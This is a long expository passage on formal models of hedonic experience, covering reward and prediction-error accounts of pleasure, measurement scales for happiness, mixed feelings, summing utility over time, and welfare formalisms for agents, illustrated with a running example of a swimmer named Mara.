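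In a third study, 421 people saw an unrelated gain or loss of $2 on each trial. Chance determined whether they received that amount or the few cents from the option they had chosen. Missing out on the $2 gain made the cents feel worse without changing what the option was worth. People later favoured options that had left them feeling better, as well as options that had paid more. Money and feeling each reinforced their choices, so feeling was only part of the "reward" if that term means everything in a model that reinforces behaviour.

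### Needs, surprise, confidence and comparison

Some researchers have proposed other quantities. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers on emotion in learning agents and treat *homeostasis*, the regulation of the body's internal state, as one of the main sources of emotion in such models. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned this into a formula for reward. The drive D measures how far the body is from its ideal state, and reward is the reduction in drive:

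D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),  r = D(H before) − D(H after)

where hᵢ is the level of one bodily variable, hᵢ* is its ideal level, and n and m determine how strongly large deviations count. If the only variable is Mara's temperature, the ideal is 37 °C and n and m are 1, then cooling to 35.5 °C in the lake has a reward of −1.5 and warming up again has +1.5. Heating her to 38 °C would have a negative reward. This explains what the original model simply assumed, that the stove is wonderful after a swim and worth little after a night in bed.

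Drive reduction doesn't explain why Mara swims, since the two rewards add up to 0. Without discounting, it is a case of shaping with −D as the potential, so any two mornings that leave her body in the same state have the same total reward. With a discount factor below 1, maximising these rewards means keeping the discounted sum of the drives as low as possible, which would favour staying in a warm bed over swimming. Mara must get something else from the lake. Moerland and colleagues describe a separate kind of reward, such as curiosity, that depends on what the agent has experienced and learned rather than on outside resources like food.

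Joffily and Coricelli (2013) start from the *free-energy principle*, a theory on which the brain tries to keep its sensations predictable. Free energy, F, is high when sensations fit the brain's model of the world badly, and it is never lower than the surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to those sensations. They define valence as the rate at which free energy falls:

valence = −dF/dt

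Suppose F equals the surprise, and over one minute the probability of what Mara senses rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Then F falls from about 0.69 to 0.11, so her valence is about 0.6 per minute. But someone can also become better at predicting bad news. Supporters of the theory usually reply that the states a living thing needs, such as a normal body temperature, have a high probability in its model, so being cold stays surprising. In that case, "predictable" covers preferences as well as beliefs.

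Hesp and colleagues (2021) work with the same theory but tie valence to confidence in one's plans. Each plan has an expected free energy, G, which is low for plans that promise good or informative results. When new evidence changes the probability P that the agent gives to each plan, the valence is

valence = −Σ [P after − P before] × G

Suppose swimming has a G of 1 and bed has a G of 3. If an observation raises the probability of swimming from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers that of bed by the same amount, the valence is −(0.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 3) = +0.4. On this account, an agent feels good when events favour the plans it already expected to go well. This fits the pleasure of being on the right track better than the pleasure of a hot stove, which someone can enjoy without having a plan.

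Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, combine reward with two comparisons:

f = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

where Q is the value the agent expected from its action and ρ is an aspiration level, the reward it would like to get. If Mara expects 4 from the stove, hopes for 6 and gets 5, and all the weights are 0.5, then f is 2.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.5. The agent learns from f, while the designer judges it by r alone. In one simulation, agents searched a small grid for food. Those that learned only from the comparison with an aspiration level collected 2,097 units of reward on average, and those that learned from plain reward collected 1,322. Every square without food disappointed the first kind of agent, so it moved on to squares it had not tried. If the aspiration level was too high, the agents became pessimistic about every square and did worse.

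This offers a reason why evolution might have made people hard to satisfy. But Dubey and colleagues measured how well the agents found food, and only assumed that f represents happiness. They explore the consequences of that assumption and acknowledge that it is simplistic compared with the research on liking and wanting.

A toothache that stays at the same level all day is a hard case for most of these proposals. Once the sufferer fully expects the pain to continue, the prediction error is zero. The drive, the free energy and the probabilities of the plans aren't changing either, so the sufferer's hedonic state is zero on all four accounts. The reward account gives a steady negative number, and so can Dubey and colleagues' formula if its weight on plain reward is large enough.

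One possible reply is that some expectations never adjust, so the brain keeps expecting a healthy tooth. Prediction error would then stay negative and could still stand for the pain. This wouldn't help drive reduction or falling free energy, because a large but constant deviation has a rate of change of zero. Defenders of these two proposals could say that pain corresponds to the level of the drive or free energy and relief to its fall, but then they need two quantities.

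### Whether any of these numbers is a feeling

*Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) collects 13 proposals about which processes make up pleasure and pain. In one of them, the neuroscientist Ben Seymour proposes that pain is the internal reinforcement signal that drives learning. But a programmer can remove the reward signal after training, and the policy will still work. If feelings were reward or prediction error, removing the signal would end the agent's feelings without changing its behavior.

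This isn't much of a problem for people. Moerland and colleagues note that an animal's reward signal comes from its own neurons, so nobody switches it off after training. Prediction errors also continue when there is nothing left to learn, because a stove that works 80% of the time still gives Mara an error of +1 or −4 every morning. A modeller can also tie emotions to value, which remains after learning has finished. But these replies depend on facts about brains, and the formal model alone would be just as correct if the reward signal had disappeared years ago.

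*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) suggests that a trained agent may never represent its reward. It discusses a study in which Han and colleagues trained a small language model to move through a maze with rewarded and penalised squares. The reward was outside the model and changed its internal connections directly, so the model had no need to represent it. However, they found a pattern of internal activity that tracked success and failure, even on unrelated maths questions. When they pushed this activity towards failure, the model expressed self-doubt and went back over its steps more often.

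Williams replies that tracking progress towards a goal is not the same as feeling good or bad. People often become more anxious as they get close to a goal, and they can enjoy a pleasant smell with no goal in mind. A calm chess player can know that she is losing without minding much. If researchers found neurons in Mara's brain whose activity tracked how her morning was going, they would need some further reason to call that activity pleasure.

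The same problem arises for a *common currency*, a single scale on which the brain compares unlike options such as food, rest and safety. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and others think that pleasantness is that scale. Williams uses the philosopher Chandra Sripada's distinction between a scale that only summarises an agent's choices and one that produces them. A utility function inferred from Mara's behaviour only summarises her choices, so it is not evidence that her brain contains any such number. To show that a scale produces choices, researchers have to change it and see whether the choices change. Gilg and colleagues strengthened an internal pattern that tracked a language model's preferences, and the model then chose tasks it would otherwise have passed over. The same intervention had no effect in a larger model.

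A scale that produces choices may still not be pleasure. Similar values help explain how people direct their attention and form habits, which need not involve any feeling. Williams also argues that feelings are passing events, while much of the value in a learning model is stored. Mara's brain, for example, stores the value of the lake while she is asleep. Carruthers could answer that a stored value becomes a feeling when she retrieves it to make a decision. Williams treats a common scale for comparing options as weak evidence of valence. That seems right, because creatures with feelings probably need some way to weigh them, but other creatures may need to weigh options too.

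He and Campero both note that people act to change their feelings as well as the world, which the formulas above leave out. For example, someone may take a painkiller and leave the injury alone. Daswani and Leike remark that an agent that tried to maximise its own happiness, as they define it, would no longer be a reinforcement learner. So if happiness is prediction error, the standard model does not include people's wish to feel better.

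In brain recordings by Rutledge and colleagues, activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives dopamine, rose with expectations and prediction errors and predicted the next happiness rating. While people were giving the rating, it was related to activity in the right anterior insula but not in the ventral striatum. A test of whether events influenced happiness through the striatum found no significant effect. The striatum may therefore process some of the causes of a mood without being where the mood occurs. The experiments on wanting and liking give a separate reason not to equate dopamine signals with pleasure.

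Defenders of prediction error can fairly say that scientists often find a correlation between two things before concluding that they are the same thing. To show that prediction error is a feeling, they would need to change prediction errors while holding everything else fixed and see whether the feeling always changed too. They would also need to specify which feeling they meant. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* attributes mood to the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes. This claim is more modest than the claim that pleasure is prediction error, and the gambling experiments support it better. Mara may be in an excellent mood all day because the stove finally works after a week of failures, but the lake water will still hurt if she goes back in that afternoon.

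## Whether pleasure minus suffering is one number

On that afternoon Mara is in an excellent mood and the water hurts. To record her net hedonic state, a modeller subtracts the suffering from the pleasure, so a pleasure of 6 and a suffering of 5 give +1. Whether this subtraction means anything depends on the kind of scale the numbers come from. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like a ranking of films. A *cardinal* scale also gives the size of the gaps between items, as Celsius does for temperature. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, like length, so one thing can be twice another.

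| What the subtraction assumes | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| A real zero, where feeling is neither good nor bad | To say which side of zero a moment is on, an ordinal scale with a fixed zero. To say that one pain is twice another, a ratio scale |
| A common unit for pleasure and suffering | Two ratio scales with the same unit |
| One value at each moment | At least an ordinal scale that ranks any two moments, including mixed ones |

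The common unit matters because halving the unit for suffering alone would change Mara's suffering score from 5 to 10 and her net state from +1 to −4.

Some researchers doubt that feelings can be measured precisely enough to give ratios. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven wrote that he could call himself happier than he was as a teenager, but not twice as happy. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng disagrees in *Happiness Surveys* (1996). He is certain that his happiness in 1995 was between two and six times his happiness in 1967, and he blames the imprecision on memory. He also couldn't say exactly how much more water he drank this morning than yesterday, but that doesn't mean water has no volume. This is a fair reply to the demand for precision, but a person can feel certain about a ratio even if there isn't one.

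*A Happy Probability* (2024), a working paper on the 0–10 ratings in happiness surveys, concludes that it is reasonable to treat them as cardinal for now. The step from 3 to 4 would then be the same increase in happiness as the step from 7 to 8, but this would not show whether a 3 is pleasant or unpleasant.

### Where zero lies

Everyday descriptions of happiness don't reliably show whether a person is above or below zero. Ng surveyed 41 graduate students in Beijing, and 26 of them described their past year as "not too happy" or "not happy", but 11 of those 26 also estimated that they had experienced more happiness than unhappiness. They may have been comparing the year with their hopes, or they may have taken "not too happy" to mean slightly happy.

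We can test proposals about the zero on two imaginary people. Ada's feelings alternate between +80 and +100, so her whole life is pleasant. The philosopher David Pearce hopes that future people will live like this, guided by what he calls "gradients of bliss". Ben's feelings alternate between −100 and −80, so his whole life is painful. Ada and Ben might still behave alike, because shifting every reward by the same amount need not change any choice. A good account of the zero should nevertheless put all of Ada's life above it and all of Ben's below.

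**Indifference to the experience continuing.** Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure as a "go" signal, which keeps an animal eating sweet food, and pain as a "stop" signal, which makes it take its weight off a wounded foot. Zero would then be the point where a person doesn't mind whether the experience continues. But whether they mind depends on what would replace it. Ada would stop an experience at +80 to get one at +100, and Ben would continue one at −80 to avoid one at −100. The test works better if the alternative is feeling nothing, as in dreamless sleep, because Ada would always want to continue and Ben would always want to stop.

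Even then, Ben might choose to stay awake because he has children to look after, so he has to answer based only on how the experience feels. A baby or an animal can't do that. Ben's actual choices are a poor substitute for his answer, because memory misleads people most when they decide how long an experience should last.

The simplest version uses the person's own average reward as the baseline and counts each moment as good or bad by how far it is above or below that average. Ada's average is 90 and Ben's is −90, so both lives alternate between −10 and +10 relative to their baselines, and this version fails the test completely.

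A subtler version draws on the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's work on *vigour*, the speed with which an animal acts. Suppose an agent has to press a stiff lever to leave a room. A press that takes time T costs 1/T in effort, and it delays the agent's return to a life that yields an average reward of ρ per unit of time. The total cost is

1/T + ρT

which is lowest when T = 1/√ρ. An agent with a ρ of 4 takes half a unit of time, and one with a ρ of 1 takes a whole unit. If ρ is zero or negative, the agent has no reason to hurry at all. So hurrying might reveal that life outside is good.

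But the formula assumes that time in the room is worth 0. If it is worth q, the best time is 1/√(ρ − q). Ada, in a room worth 80 with a life outside worth 84, and Ben, in a room worth −84 with a life outside worth −80, therefore both take half a unit of time. Their vigour shows that outside is better than inside, just as Mara's sprint home from the lake shows that she prefers the stove. It doesn't show whether either place is worth more than 0. Dayan reportedly came to think that vigour was the wrong place to look for the zero and suggested prediction error instead. But prediction error averages zero for both Ada and Ben once they know what to expect.

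Kahneman and colleagues compare good and bad feelings with hot and cold, which differ in quality but have scales that meet at a neutral point. In a standard demonstration, a person puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other. After a while, neither hand feels hot or cold. Each hand has adapted to a different temperature, but the neutral experience is the same. Kahneman and colleagues think this shared experience can be used to match feelings across time and even between people.

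This gives the right answer for Ada and Ben, provided "neutral" describes how an experience feels, not what a person is used to. Evidence is hard to get because neither of them has ever felt neutral, so Ben might use the word for his −80s. If he did, we would need to know whether the pain had faded, like the warmth in the pail, or whether he had only changed what he calls it.

The essay on Reducing Suffering suggests a possible physical basis for a neutral point. Pain receptors may signal only bad things and sweetness receptors mostly good things, so neutral could be the gap between them. An investigator could check this in Ben without relying on what he says. But receptors are only the first stage of the process, and people learn to like chilli peppers, which activate pain receptors, so a signal that starts out bad can become part of a pleasure.

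### A unit for pleasure and suffering

Francis Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), proposed measuring pleasure in *just-perceivable increments*, the smallest increases a person can notice. He assumed that all such increments are equal, for all pleasures and all people. Under this assumption, an hour of a pleasure ten increments above zero is worth ten hours of a pleasure one increment above zero, or one hour of that weaker pleasure for each of ten people.

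Ng turned this into a questionnaire. His unit, the util, is one just-perceivable increment of enjoyment lasting the shortest perceivable time. Suppose someone takes 50 seconds to drink a coffee, enjoys it at an average of two increments, and can't perceive an enjoyment shorter than half a second. Those 50 seconds contain 100 half-second intervals, so the coffee is worth 2 × 100 = 200 utils. The students estimated the utils in a snack or drink they moderately liked and then compared a typical week with it.

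| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Utils in one serving | 413 |
| Happiness in a week, in servings | 653 |
| Unhappiness in a week, in servings | 398 |
| Net happiness in a week, in servings | 245 |

The students could evidently use the method, and about half thought the detailed questions gave a more accurate ratio of happiness to unhappiness than their first guess. But their answers may not be comparable. The standard deviation for one serving was 514 utils, more than the average, so either the students enjoyed their snacks very differently or they were guessing. Ng also spent about an hour explaining his concepts beforehand, and he accepts that this could have affected the answers.

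Just-perceivable increments might not be equal in size either. The smallest change people can notice in a stimulus is often a fixed percentage of it. Suppose that percentage is 10%, and felt pain grows in proportion to the stimulus. Pain then rises from 10 to 100 in about 24 steps, and from 100 to 1,000 in another 24. Counting steps treats the two rises as equal, although the second is ten times as large, so the count would understate severe pain.

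Ng also suggests using gambles. Suppose Mara prefers vanilla ice cream to lemon by 100 utils, and is indifferent between lemon for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of vanilla and a 1% chance of a painful burn. The burn must then be 100 / 0.01 = 10,000 utils worse than the vanilla. This puts a pleasure and a pain on one scale, but that scale is decision utility. If Mara counts only half of a pain when she decides, 10,000 will be too low a figure for how much worse the burn feels.

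Some people hold that no amount of pleasure can outweigh severe enough suffering. Edgeworth took it as an axiom that all pleasures are commensurable, but when discussing how to distribute wealth, he wrote that refined pleasures, however plentiful, cannot make up for excessive physical privation. In that discussion he considered the assumption that having nothing means infinite pain.

The weaker version of the objection is that no human life is long enough to contain the pleasure needed to outweigh a minute of torture. An 80-year life has about 42 million minutes, so if pleasure never exceeds +10 a minute, a lifetime's pleasure totals at most about 420 million. A minute of torture at −1 billion would outweigh all of it. This version is compatible with measuring pleasure and suffering in one unit.

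On the stronger version, no amount of pleasure can outweigh torture, so no finite number can represent how bad torture is. Minus infinity doesn't work well either, because a minute of torture and a year of it would get the same score. The model would need two numbers, one for severe suffering and one for pleasure, and would compare the second only when the first was tied. This ranking would also break the continuity axiom, since Mara would have to refuse any gamble that added the slightest risk of torture, even to gain a lifetime of joy. People cross busy roads to buy ice cream, which seems to count against this view because they risk severe suffering for a small pleasure. A defender can reply that people ignore tiny risks, or that someone choosing in comfort doesn't appreciate what torture is like.

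### Good and bad at the same moment

One of Ng's students rejected the exercise, writing that happiness and suffering are "two separate things, not summable". Whether the two can occur together is partly an empirical question.

In 2001, Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and John Cacioppo asked people how they felt after watching *Life Is Beautiful*, a film in which a father in a concentration camp hides the horror from his son by pretending it is a game. They also asked students who were moving out of their dormitories or graduating. People were more likely to report feeling both happy and sad in these situations than in ordinary circumstances. In a later experiment by Larsen and colleagues, people gambled for money and held down one button while they felt good and another while they felt bad. They were more likely to hold both at once when they won the smaller of two possible prizes or lost the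 smaller of two possible amounts.

The psychologist James Russell and others have questioned such findings. People might switch quickly between two feelings instead of having both at once. The buttons make slow switching less likely, but someone could keep both pressed while their attention moves back and forth. Also, "happy" and "sad" name whole emotions, so feeling both need not mean feeling pleasure and displeasure together.

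Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed a model that expects mixed feelings. It gives positive and negative evaluation separate dimensions, which can move in opposite directions, rise together, or change one at a time. It also holds that positivity is slightly ahead when nothing much is happening, and that negativity grows faster as events become more intense. With invented numbers, this could look like

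positivity = 1 + good input,  negativity = 1.25 × bad input

On a dull evening with no input, Mara is at (1, 0). On the afternoon in the lake, with a good input of 5 and a bad input of 4, she is at (6, 5). Subtracting suffering from pleasure gives +1 in both cases, though the two states differ in almost every other way.

| | (6, 5) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Net state | +1 | +1 |
| After something removes the suffering | +6 | +1 |
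| After the pleasure ends | −5 | 0 |
| If suffering should count double | −4 | +1 |

Someone who knows only that Mara's pleasure minus her suffering is +1 can't tell whether a painkiller would help her. They also can't correct that number later if the unit for suffering turns out to be wrong.

Brain imaging gives some support to both views. Chikazoe and colleagues (2014) found patterns of activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, that tracked how pleasant pictures were and carried over to tastes, which suggests a shared code for very different pleasures. Lindquist and colleagues (2016) pooled nearly 400 imaging studies and found little evidence for a single system that rises with pleasure and falls with displeasure, or for a separate system for each. Many of the same regions responded to both. Lee and colleagues (2024) compared lasting pain from capsaicin, the substance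 that makes chillies hot, with lasting pleasure from chocolate. They could predict from brain activity both how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was and how intense it was, and the two predictions relied on largely different parts of the same regions.

A region that responds to both pleasure and pain could still contain separate groups of neurons for each, since a scanner averages over many cells. And if participants rate their feelings on a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, a computer model trained on those ratings will be fitted to a single scale in brain activity. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) instead studied people's responses to a bittersweet animated film. In some cortical areas, they found consistent patterns of activity during mixed feelings that differed from those during purely good or bad ones. Fast switching between good and bad feelings would not obviously produce such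 patterns. The safest choice for a modeller is to store pleasure and suffering as separate numbers and subtract only when a question requires it.

### A felt tone or an attitude

What a modeller should measure also depends on what pleasure is. Aydede (2017), in *A Contemporary Account of Sensory Pleasure*, discusses two families of theory. *Felt-tone* theories hold that pleasant sensations share something in how they feel, while *attitude* theories hold that they share only the person's attitude towards them. Chris Heathwood's attitude theory, for example, holds that a sensation is a pleasure at a given moment if and only if the person wants it, at that moment and for its own sake, to be occurring.

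The main difficulty for felt-tone theories is that pleasures seem to have nothing in common. Aydede lists the taste of dark chocolate, the feel of a chilled peach and the opening of Albinoni's *Adagio*, and can't find by introspection what unites them apart from feeling good. How one feeling could be the opposite of another is also puzzling. If pleasure and displeasure are two tones, each has a natural zero where it is absent, and a modeller can ask people how strong each one is. But the two tones need not share a unit or cancel out, just as a sweet taste is not a negative amount of a bitter one.

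Attitude theories explain the opposition easily, since a person can be for a sensation or against it. They also support the first proposal about the zero, because the neutral point is where the person has no wish either way about the sensation. The common unit would be the strength of the wish. These theories can also handle Mara's mixed state, since she can want the glow in her chest and want to be rid of the ache in her feet. But the modeller then has to add up wishes about separate sensations, and Heathwood explains desire only as favouring something or giving it a mental "thumbs up", which doesn't supply a unit.

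Aydede has other objections. If the difference lay only in attitude, a smell would feel the same on a day when you love it as on a day when you hate it. Young children and animals would also need desires about their own sensations, which is hard to believe. And we normally say that we want a sensation because it is pleasant, but this theory reverses that explanation. His own account combines a felt difference with a desire-like role.

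A modeller can't infer pleasure from choices under either family of theories. In Heathwood's theory, the relevant desire is for a sensation the person is having now, so a craving for the next dose doesn't count. Self-reports can also be ambiguous. Aydede describes a watermelon farmer who is tired of the taste but enjoys a bite because it means the crop is ripe early and will sell well. Asked how pleasant the bite was, the farmer may rate the taste, the good news or both. Mara's reports could be ambiguous in the same way when her mood is excellent but the water hurts.

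### Adding up a morning

Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record the height of a person's pleasure. The happiness in any period would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Kahneman and colleagues worked out when such a sum is justified. They call the goodness of a whole episode its *total utility*, and they state three conditions for adding it up from instant utility, the feeling at each moment:

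- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its total utility.
- Raising instant utility at any time never lowers the total.
- If one stretch is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after it.

The proof divides time into equal intervals. The third condition makes the contributions of the intervals independent, so that the total is a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), where x is the instant utility in each interval. By the first condition, a single good interval surrounded by neutral ones is worth the same wherever it occurs, so all the functions V are the same. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral:

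total utility = ∫ v(instant utility) dt,  with v(0) = 0

Instant utility needs only an ordinal scale with a fixed zero. The function v converts it to a ratio scale, but someone has to find v by judging whole episodes. Suppose Mara spends five minutes in the lake at −2 and ten by the stove at +5. If v keeps these values unchanged, the total is −10 + 50 = +40. If v turns −2 into −12, which preserves the order and the zero, the total is −60 + 50 = −10. To choose between these two versions of v, the modeller needs to know how many minutes by the stove would make up for five in the lake. The modeller doesn't need v if two episodes always keep their order when both improve by the same amount for the same length of time. That further condition requires instant utility to be cardinal.

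Summing pleasure and pain over time strictly limits how much pain a short pleasure can justify. If two minutes of pleasure follow an hour of pain, the pleasure must be more than 30 times as intense as the pain to make the whole worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who don't regret their addiction are neglecting how long the bad periods last.

Kahneman and colleagues apply the third condition to feelings, not activities. It would fail for activities, because whether a walk or a book is better in the afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. But the walk feels worse after tennis, and the measure of instant utility already includes that. Likewise, a fever changes how the stove feels, and the measure includes that change, so the fever doesn't invalidate the sum.

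A life that improves is a harder case because the integral counts only the time spent at each level. A life that goes from misery to joy therefore has the same total as one with the same feelings in reverse. One of Ng's students objected that he would call a period happy if it summed to zero but kept getting better. Ng considers this a mistake of memory, like short-sightedness about the past. People often enjoy looking back on how far they have come, but that enjoyment is already part of the later feelings. If the student still prefers the improving life even when both lives contain the same momentary feelings, he must value something about the life other than its feelings, or reject the claim that the order of feelings doesn't matter.

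The sum is also valid only if the scale stays the same throughout. Kahneman and colleagues expect this condition to fail when situations differ radically, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Mara can compare this morning's swim with yesterday's, but not with her first bath, because she doesn't remember it.

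## Three formalisms that try to hold strategy and feeling together

Even if a modeller had settled all of this and could plot Mara's net hedonic state for every minute of her life, the standard model could represent that curve only as reward, which would also have to explain her choices. Three formalisms represent welfare in other ways. Oesterheld infers it from a person's body, treated as a physical object like any other. Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, scores it separately from reward. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's 2021 theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, makes it depend on which computations the universe runs.

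### A person as a pattern of cells

Once a modeller drops the agent boundary, it is no longer obvious which objects in the world have welfare or what each object's utility function is. Oesterheld asks these questions about a *cellular automaton*, a toy universe made of cells. Each cell is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule determines the next state of the whole universe from its current one. Any finite set of cells, together with their states, is an object. In such a universe, Mara and the lake would both be enormous patterns of cells that follow the same rule.

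To find out what a pattern wants, he uses Bayes' rule:

P(u | Mara) = P(Mara | u) × P(u) / P(Mara)

"Mara" here means that her pattern exists at a particular time step, and u is a utility function over entire histories of the universe. P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(Mara | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this pattern there. P(Mara) is the sum of P(Mara | u) × P(u) over every u, so the results add up to 1.

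Suppose 1,000 different patterns could fill the space Mara takes up, and only ten of them, including hers, would get a body into the lake and then to a warm stove.

| Possible utility function | P(u) | P(Mara given u) | Product | P(u given Mara) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swims followed by a warm stove | 0.01 | 1/10 | 0.00100 | 50% |
| More disorder in the universe | 0.09 | 1/1,000 | 0.00009 | 5% |
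| Indifference to everything | 0.90 | 1/1,000 | 0.00090 | 45% |

Mara's body increases disorder, but almost any other pattern would too, so this is poor evidence that she wants disorder. Very few patterns involve swimming and then warming up, so seeing her do both makes it much more probable that this is her goal, even though it started out unlikely.

Her welfare is the average of all the utility functions, weighted by these probabilities:

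welfare = Σ P(u | Mara) × u(history)

If the first function gives 3 to a usual swim and 1 to a lie-in, and the other two don't distinguish between them, the swim raises her welfare by 0.50 × (3 − 1) = 1. For a rock, nearly all the probability should go to indifference, so its welfare would hardly vary with what happens. The welfare of the universe is the sum of the welfare of every object at every time step.

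This formula encodes preferences. Since u ranks entire histories, Mara's welfare today could depend on whether someone drains the lake a century after her death. The formula also assigns her a welfare while she is under anaesthetic, because her pattern still exists. Her utility function can refer to the states of her own brain, so it can include a wish to be happy, but the formula treats that wish the same way as a wish for a clean lake.

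The imaginary chooser deals with one of the problems that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Because the chooser is roughly rational, the formula won't assign Mara a goal opposite to whatever she brings about. But Oesterheld acknowledges that a purely physical world contains no "true intentions" to discover, so he equates an object's goal with the goal of an entity that might have chosen it. That entity's goal can differ from what the object itself wants. A hen bred to lay 300 eggs a year is an excellent choice for someone who wants eggs, and "more eggs" is a simple goal, so the formula could count higher egg production as an improvement in the hen's welfare, even though the hen may not want to lay more eggs.

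Another problem is that the sum counts overlapping objects separately. It includes Mara, Mara without her left hand, and Mara plus her towel, and each may get a share of her goals. A pattern of 100 cells contains 2¹⁰⁰ sets of cells, and each added cell doubles that number, so large bodies could outweigh small ones unless the extra sets are mostly indifferent. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Nobody can calculate the total to check, because the sum runs over all possible utility functions and no algorithm can compute the simplicity prior he suggests.

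Some older difficulties remain. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, and so is its weight in the total. In a universe that never ends, the total may be infinite or depend on the order in which its terms are added, although comparing two histories term by term sometimes avoids this. P(Mara | u) depends on what a rational chooser would do, which decision theorists still dispute.

### A person as a memory that changes

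Thomas keeps the agent boundary and adds what the standard model leaves out, a full description of the agent. In his *agent-environment process*, four things happen at each time step t:

Sₜ ~ dₛ(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)
Pₜ = fₚ(Sₜ)
Mₜ ~ dₘ(Mₜ₋₁, Pₜ)
Aₜ = fₐ(Mₜ)

The sign ~ means that the quantity on the left is random, with probabilities given by the right. S is the state of the environment, which depends on its previous state and the agent's last action. P is the perception, everything about the environment that affects the agent at that moment. M is the agent state, which Thomas calls memory, and A is the action. When Mara steps into the lake, the cold reaches her as part of P, her brain and body change from one M to the next, and the new M determines whether she stays in. All her learning happens in dₘ. A reward is optional and, if present, is part of the perception.

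The process has two scores. *Performance* depends on the environment and the agent's actions. The quality of the agent's *qualia*, meaning felt experiences such as pain or the redness of red, depends on the probabilities of all its perceptions, memories and actions over its lifetime. So the model can represent a Mara who does well and feels terrible. Thomas's motivating example is a rat that learns to move to another compartment when a light comes on. An experimenter can train it with electric shocks or with food, and the rat may behave the same way after either, even though the two kinds of training are very different.

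He assumes, without arguing for it, that artificial agents have experiences, in order to explore what would follow. He also assumes that a process in an agent feels like whatever process in the human brain plays the same role. Each of his measures of experience relies on such an assumed parallel.

The simplest measure is the total reward, with later rewards discounted. Thomas shows that anyone can raise it without limit and leave the agent's behaviour alone. A device adds a bonus c to each reward before it reaches the agent, and the agent subtracts c again before using it. At the end of an episode, the device adds a larger bonus of c / (1 − γ), which stands for all the bonuses that would follow if the episode never ended. He proves that the quality score rises by

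c / (1 − γ)

for every episode, while performance doesn't change. If c is 10, γ is 0.9 and each of Mara's mornings is an episode, she gets an extra 10 when she enters the lake and an extra 100 by the stove, and 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. Over a month of 30 mornings her score rises by 3,000, though she makes the same choices for the same reasons.

Nobody even has to build the device. A computer stores a reward as a row of bits, but the bits alone don't determine what they represent. In Thomas's example, the same 32 bits can stand for a number of about 2.7 × 10²³ or for the letters "asdf". A programmer could announce that the bits in one register now stand for a number 10 higher than before, and that every instruction using the register subtracts 10 first. The machine would be physically unchanged, but its measured happiness would rise.

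Thomas calls a measure *representation-exploitable* if relabelling can change it in this way, and *representation-robust* if it can't. The sum of prediction errors is also representation-exploitable. Lowering every value estimate by 50 raises each error by (1 − 0.9) × 50 = 5 when γ is 0.9, and the programmer can again cancel the effect on behaviour. Thomas also accepts the evidence that dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking, which weakens the case for identifying prediction error with pleasure. A modeller could defend either measure by claiming that only one way of reading the bits is correct, but would then need a theory of mind to determine which.

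The measure he develops furthest looks at whether experience makes the agent more likely to repeat what it just did:

L = (probability of the action after learning) / (probability of the action before learning)

Both probabilities are for the same situation. If Mara's probability of swimming rises from 0.80 to 0.84 after a good morning, L is 1.05. If it instead falls to 0.72 because the stove was out, L is 0.90. Thomas proves that this measure is robust when the situations and the policy's parameters are discrete, because renaming a situation, action or parameter doesn't change the action's probability and so doesn't change the ratio. He conjectures that the result also holds for continuous quantities.

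He then points out that an agent can learn the same lesson mostly through high ratios or mostly through low ones. Here are two ways for Mara to learn that swimming is better, starting from an even chance.

| Way of learning | After a swim | After a morning in bed | Average rise in P(swim) | Average L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reinforces the last action | P(swim) becomes 0.60, L = 1.20 | P(bed) becomes 0.52, L = 1.04 | 0.04 | 1.12 |
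| Always inhibits the last action | P(swim) becomes 0.48, L = 0.96 | P(bed) becomes 0.40, L = 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Both versions of Mara improve equally fast on average, but only the first has a good life by this measure. It fits the difference between a child who learns from encouragement and one who learns from scolding, but it fits other feelings much less well. Once Mara has nothing left to learn, L is 1 both by the stove and in the lake, and it would be 1 throughout a toothache. One version of the score adds up L over all time steps without subtracting the neutral 1, so a long life in which Mara learns nothing scores higher than a short, happy one.

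Applying the ratio to a whole person is harder still. It works for the learning algorithm Thomas studies because that algorithm stores its policy settings separately from everything else. He finds no general way to separate an agent's habits from its beliefs about its present circumstances. If Mara hears a thunderstorm coming, her probability of swimming might drop from 0.80 to 0.10. A ratio comparing her whole agent state before and after would be 0.125, as if she had just had a dreadful experience, when she has only learned that a storm is coming.

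*Entropy*, which measures how unpredictable something is, is also robust. It depends only on probabilities, so relabelling can't affect it when the possible values are discrete. Thomas gives the total entropy of an agent's perceptions as one measure that passes his test. But a prisoner whose torturers keep surprising him would score higher on it than someone dozing by a fire, so a measure can pass the test without capturing how anyone feels.

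The reinforcement ratio depends on how action probabilities change with experience, so the machine that looks up Mara's actions in a table would get much the same score as Mara. This is another oddity of the ratio, since the model was built to include what happens inside the agent.

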